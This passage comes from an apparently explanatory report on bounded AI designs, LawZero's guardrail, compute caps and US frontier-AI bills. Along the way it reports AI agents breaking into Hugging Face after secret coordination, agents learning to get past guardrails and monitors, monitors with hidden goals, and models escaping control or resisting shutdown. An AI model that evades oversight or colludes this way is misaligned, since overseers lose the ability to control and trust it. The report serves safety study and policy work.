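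Some work on general models does bear indirectly on bounded designs. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, scored 13 models on three factors, using 29 sets of tasks, and multiplied the results:

loss-of-control score = misaligned motive × harmful capability × ability to evade monitoring

They then ran each model through 400 simulated cases and counted a case as a failure only if the model achieved a harmful objective and escaped detection. The scores correlated strongly with the failure rates, at 0.84, where 1 is a perfect correlation. That figure is uncertain because there were only 13 models, and a standard calculation gives a plausible range of about 0.54 to 0.95.

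If the factors multiply, a design could make a system much safer by bringing one of them close to zero. A model that scores 0.5 on all three has a product of 0.125, and cutting any one factor to 0.05 reduces the product to 0.0125. Capability limits and goal-free predictors are each meant to reduce one of these factors. But the experiment didn't include a system with any factor near zero, so it doesn't show that the pattern holds there.

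Researchers have put parts of several bounded and auditable designs under pressure. The closest tests, all from work discussed in earlier sections, are these:

| Design | Closest test so far | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Capability limits | O'Brien and colleagues retrained filtered models for up to 10,000 steps | Larger models, and general skills such as persuasion |
| Fixed permissions | Debenedetti and colleagues ran CaMeL against a collection of planted instructions | Attackers who adapt to CaMeL, and a model with harmful goals |
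| Predictors without goals | None on the Scientist AI Predictor | Everything specific to the design |
| Proofs | A tester found a memory error in software beneath a verified compression program | World models of anything physical |
| Readable internals | An independent replication disputed whether sparse circuits match a model's real computations | A planted fault for examiners to find |

No one appears to have published a red-team test of Scientist AI or of a complete Guaranteed Safe AI system that acts in the physical world. That is mainly because neither is ready for one.

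A useful test of the Predictor would check whether its mistakes share a cause. Suppose testers write 1,000 harmful plans, ten for each of 100 kinds of danger, and the Predictor seriously underestimates the risk of ten plans. If its mistakes are independent, they should be spread over nine or ten kinds of danger. If all ten involve slow emotional manipulation, they almost certainly share a cause, which would weaken the argument that dangerous Predictors are rare. The testers would also need an agent that revises its plans after each rejection, since the guardrail is meant to work against such an agent.

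For a Guaranteed Safe AI system, one team could look for events that the world model rules out, and another could look for outcomes that the specification allows but people would reject, such as a nearly empty hospital battery just before a power cut. A verified firewall like the one ARIA envisions would be an easier first target than a power grid, because testers could send it as many packets as they liked and check each decision against the written rules without putting anyone at risk.

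## Whether limited systems help if others build unlimited ones

A bounded design would protect people only from the systems that use it, even if it passed every red-team test. Suppose five companies build agents without limits, and each has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%. If a sixth company starts selling a perfectly safe system and the other five change nothing, the chance is still 9.6%. If one of the five switches to the safe design, the chance falls to 7.8%.

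A safe design could lower that total in three ways. It could displace dangerous systems because customers or developers prefer it, it could defend people against those systems, or governments could require it by law.

### Displacing general agents

Limited systems would have to do the work people now use general agents for, at a similar price and speed, to displace those agents. Recent work by Claude, a general agent, includes both the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and the security proofs for 123 software libraries. No limited system has shown a comparable range. The best ones do one kind of work very well, as AlphaFold does with proteins, or handle routine tasks inside a single business application.

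Limited systems could still win many individual markets. A hospital that wants software to read X-rays doesn't need a system that can also write code. But if limited systems took $60 billion of a $100 billion market, the other $40 billion could pay for training the next general model. The customers who kept buying general systems would probably be those with long, fast-moving tasks, where Gwern's economic argument for agents is strongest.

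Bengio's long-term answer is a safe agent that can do general work. In the interview with Rob Wiblin for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he describes building it from the Predictor. A program would use the Predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal and how likely it is to cause harm, then choose an action accordingly. Bengio expects training to cost about as much as it does for today's models. He also expects the result to be more capable, because a system that learns the causes behind its data should cope better when conditions change.

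Wiblin doubted this, since companies would presumably be investing in the method if it made models more capable. Bengio replied that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that companies are so focused on beating each other that they consider only small changes to their current methods. LawZero has since published the mathematics for the Predictor, so the first reason is now much weaker. The second may well be true, but it's also a reason to expect slow adoption.

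LawZero hopes to change companies' minds with two kinds of experiment. In the first, it would train small models, with fewer than 10 billion parameters, from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the second, it would further train a larger existing model, which is much cheaper but loses the mathematical guarantee. LawZero aims to show in both cases that honesty improves and ability doesn't fall.

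The second part may be hard to show. Bengio says most of the open-weight models his team tried score worse on standard benchmarks after a little further training on anything, probably because their developers had trained them too closely to the tests. If a model's score drops after Scientist AI training, the cause could therefore be the method itself or the loss of this advantage, which any further training might bring about.

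Even a successful experiment wouldn't displace other AI systems by itself. A competitive safe agent would need about as much computing power as a leading commercial model, and Bengio says LawZero couldn't afford that without companies, governments or large donors. Wiblin suggests that a company losing the current race might gamble on a different method, but neither he nor Bengio names such a company. In *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026), LawZero's vice-president Catherine Saine says only that "maybe" the organisation will end up with a new model to rival ChatGPT or Claude.

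### A guardrail on other companies' agents

LawZero's first product is meant to work alongside dangerous systems instead of replacing them. According to Be Giant, it would be a guardrail on systems such as Claude and Gemini.

Companies already use monitors, and Bengio sees a problem with each of the two main kinds. A small, specialised network is cheap, but a more capable agent may find a weakness in it. A full language model is harder to fool but may have hidden goals. Wiblin mentions that Anthropic used Mythos to monitor Mythos, which saves training a second model but could give the monitor the same faults as the agent. A Predictor trained differently might at least fail in different cases from the agent.

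Wiblin estimated that an independent monitor as capable as the agent would double the computing bill, because it means training two models. Bengio called this "roughly right" but thinks a guardrail could need less computing, since it specialises in predicting harm. Companies might accept even a doubled bill if customers or insurers insisted on a monitor, but not if a close rival was spending the same money on a better agent.

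The guardrail's reliability may be a bigger problem than its cost. Bengio accepts that no guardrail is perfect and calls the completely adversarial case "hopeless", since an agent trained to get past a guardrail will eventually find a way. His solution is to train the agent and the guardrail together, as one network, so that the agent never learns to exploit questions on which the guardrail is unreliable. LawZero can't do this with Claude or Gemini, because other companies train them, so its first planned use of the guardrail lacks the best protection. The guardrail could still reject any action whose risk was uncertain, but this would make the agent less useful.

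A guardrail also covers only the agents whose operators install it. Suppose three of the five companies adopt one that prevents 90% of the catastrophes their agents would otherwise cause. Each of the three then has a 0.2% chance of causing one, and the chance that at least one of the five does so falls from 9.6% to 4.5%. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the two companies that refused, which may well be the least careful of the five. Companies would also have to use the guardrail in their own laboratories. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test with OpenAI's product safeguards switched off.

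Some defences don't need an AI company's cooperation. A water company can install verified software, such as the firewall ARIA favoured after it changed course, no matter who builds the agents that might attack its systems. But this only protects against attacks on software, not against a new pathogen or an agent that persuades an employee to let it in.

### LawZero's funding and timing

Bengio told Wiblin that LawZero had raised about US$35 million from philanthropists. On 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a much larger sum, "up to CAD $300 million" from Canada and Germany. Seven months earlier, the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) had described work like LawZero's only as a potential area for cooperation.

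BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that the money will pay for more researchers, a Berlin office and computing infrastructure in Canada. LawZero had about 40 staff in July, and its executive director, Sam Ramadori, told Patriquin it could reach 100 within a year.

C$300 million is a little over US$200 million, or about 0.2% of the $100 billion that Wiblin gave as the scale of LawZero's competitors. Bengio thought hundreds of millions would be enough for a convincing demonstration, but that a full-scale model would take billions. The funding therefore makes the guardrail much more plausible without making LawZero a competitor to the leading companies.

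The guardrail may still come too late. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and companies would then have to test them, connect them to their agents and decide to pay for them. Bengio therefore plans to produce a usable version early. He calls this first version "scrappy", and it would probably not meet the conditions that the mathematics depends on. Stronger versions would follow if there was time. On the possibility that the work isn't finished soon enough, he said that even a 1% chance of everyone dying is unacceptable, so the attempt is worth making. That is a good reason to fund the work even though it may not be finished in time.

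Wiblin also put the case for working on current systems instead. He said many safety researchers think that fixing the worst faults in these systems might cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%. A far better design might then cut it from 10% to zero, a reduction only a quarter as large. Bengio replied that people should do both, and that developing the alternative would cost a small fraction of what companies now spend. His reply seems right as long as the fixes work. If they fail in more capable systems, as Bengio fears, the alternative would reduce the risk by much more than ten percentage points.

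### Keep the Future Human

A law could bind companies that would never choose a limited design. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposes such a law in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the essay *Keep the Future Human*. Aguirre argues that the gravest dangers come from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. His law is meant to prevent systems that have all three at full strength, at least until someone can show that they are controllable, and to allow the rest.

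The quickest measure would be strict liability, under which developers pay for harm even if they were not careless. In some cases executives could face criminal charges. Developers could avoid this regime by making a safety case that their system is weak, narrow or passive, or that it comes with sufficient guarantees. A capable personal assistant with modest abilities would qualify, and so would a self-driving car or a highly intelligent system that can't act on its own.

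These exemptions closely match the designs this field has proposed. Narrow systems have limited tasks, passive ones give advice, and Guaranteed Safe AI aims to supply the guarantees. The law would therefore give developers a financial reason to choose a bounded design, something the market does not currently do.

Liability works poorly for the worst harms, because a company can't pay more in damages than it owns, and there may be nobody left to sue it. Aguirre accepts that liability is unsuitable for large-scale risks and wants licensing to follow it. At the highest tier, a developer would need quantitative guarantees of safety and control before it could start building. Nobody can currently give such guarantees for a large general model, so the requirement would amount to a ban for now.

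Limits on computing power would back up these rules. Aguirre proposes two starting caps, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations:

- The total computation behind any model's output, including training, may not exceed 10^27 FLOP.
- A system may not run faster than 10^20 FLOP per second.

A data centre working at 10^20 FLOP per second would reach the first cap in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. If a model needs 10^12 FLOP to generate one token, the second cap allows 100 million tokens a second, enough for a million copies generating 100 tokens a second each. About 1,200 agents took part in the secret exchanges before the Hugging Face attack, so a regulator worried about large groups of agents would need a much lower cap. Aguirre allows for adjustment.

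Enforcement would rely on advanced AI chips, which are expensive and which only a few companies can make, so a regulator would have few firms to deal with. Security features in the hardware could confirm where a chip is, restrict which other chips it can connect to, and let it perform only a licensed amount of work. If the regulator withheld the next licence, the model would stop. This would provide an off switch outside the model's software, but it would help only if someone decided to use it in time.

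Aguirre admits that the caps would weaken over time. As hardware got faster, the rules would apply to ever smaller groups of chips, and better algorithms would let developers reach the same ability with less computing. If a dangerous system needs 8 × 10^27 FLOP today and that amount halves every year, the system will fit under the cap in three years. The plan also requires the United States and China each to decide against building superintelligence. They would then have to reach an agreement that both can verify, because a developer can avoid a national ban by moving to another country.

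That political condition is the weakest part of the plan. Bengio gives one reason it might become easier to meet, which is that governments resist regulation partly because they fear safety rules would slow their own companies and help rivals. A working safe design would reduce that disadvantage, so a demonstration from LawZero could help even if few customers bought the product.

### What the American proposals would require

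By early December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. Judging from their account, none of the bills would require a bounded design:

| Proposal | Who examines the models | Main power | Does it require a bounded design? |
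|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | The government sets binding standards and can limit how fast capabilities grow | No, but its standards could in principle demand one |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before they release a model | No, but approval could in principle depend on one |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | The government can block dangerous models | No, and it sets no binding federal safety standards |

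The SAFE AI Act comes closest. It would let the regulator make companies state and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this could effectively forbid fully automated AI research. But these bounds apply to how a company develops its models, and a model that improved slowly could still have unlimited effects. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties, which resembles Aguirre's first step without his exemptions for limited systems. Emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost at once, while most of the other measures would take 18 months to begin.

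None of the three is law, and earlier bills have moved slowly. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, described Senate proposals with no timetable for a vote: Kennedy's bill, a proposal by Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence and a safety bill from Josh Hawley.

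Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays Politico's account of a leaked draft bill that Anthropic has circulated. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's controls. The burden of proof would fall on the government to show that serious harm was close, whereas under a bounded design the developer has to show in advance that harm will stay within limits.

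Companies commit to less under the White House accord than the bills would require. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. The commitments are voluntary and concern how companies manage risk, so a company could meet them while building an agent with no limits.

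Auditing a company doesn't make its model auditable. An auditor might confirm that the company has a qualified safety team, keeps complete logs and pauses its tests after every serious alert, and still not know why the model took a particular action. Conversely, a careless company could publish a small sparse model whose circuits anyone can examine.

Most proposals for outside evaluation fall somewhere between the two. A letter to the Senate from Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups (ARI, 2026) calls for mandatory, independent auditing of models, not only disclosure by companies. Evaluators who can test a model directly will learn more than those who read only its developer's paperwork. But the games with planted faults showed that even well-equipped investigators can miss a lot in a model that wasn't designed to be readable. A law could require access straight away, but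 explaining a leading model's behaviour depends on unfinished research.

### The case for general agents with safeguards

The leading laboratories accept that advanced AI could be catastrophic but build general agents anyway, and their published arguments for doing so overlap. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) cites greater abundance, faster economic growth and new scientific knowledge as potential benefits. Some of these benefits are now real, and some improve safety. For example, a general model produced the proofs for 123 libraries, and so far nobody has shown that a bounded model could have done so.

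In its essay, OpenAI also argues for releasing increasingly powerful systems one at a time, so that developers and society can learn from each before the next arrives. OpenAI's changes after the Hugging Face incident are an example. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, September 2026) reports that the company has also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which fell short of its standards for alignment.

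Learning from failures works only if people can recover from them. It can show how agents misuse a package service, but it is a poor way to find out whether a far more capable system will resist shutdown. A model can also behave well through several releases and then fail in a situation that never arose during them.

The third argument is Anthropic's belief that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it's better for cautious developers to lead. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) also holds that some serious safety problems may appear only in very capable models, so researchers need access to such models to study them. According to Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), a leading position is also supposed to give the company influence in Washington, which it can use to argue for adequate rules.

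The argument that a cautious company should stay in the race to superintelligence could be strong, depending on the numbers. Suppose the cautious company would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it got there first, and a careless one 15%. If each is equally likely to get there first, the average risk is 10%. If the cautious company withdraws, the risk is 15%, so staying lowers the risk by five percentage points. But staying may also speed up the race and leave everyone less time for safety. If that raises both companies' risks by half, to 7.5% and 22.5%, the average is 15% and the benefit is gone. The benefit also disappears if the cautious company is wrong about being safer.

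In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to laboratory staff published in October, Bengio (2026) rejects the claims that America must build advanced AI before China and that each company must build it before its rivals. He writes that no country or company is prepared to build it safely, so it matters much less who builds it first. He also thinks that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, and that regulation won't arrive in time even though the companies ask for it. The letter quotes Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic and described colleagues as resigned to the race and trying to make their own part of it as safe as possible.

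Hashim argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. If he is right, Anthropic's position as a leading AI developer has not given it the kind of influence that was supposed to justify that position. An Anthropic spokesperson, quoted by Bot Mutiny, called the proposals sensible and said the company had been advocating them to federal and state lawmakers since June.

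Bengio has an interest in the outcome, since the letter also invites readers to join LawZero and similar groups. He told Wiblin that people in any organisation, including himself, tend to believe what makes them feel good about their work. The letter acknowledges that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack.

An employee's choice to stay or leave depends more on their job than on the company's overall case. Someone who improves the monitoring of agents already in use might do more good by staying, since LawZero has no replacement for that monitoring yet. The argument for staying is much weaker for someone whose work mostly speeds up the next model's release.
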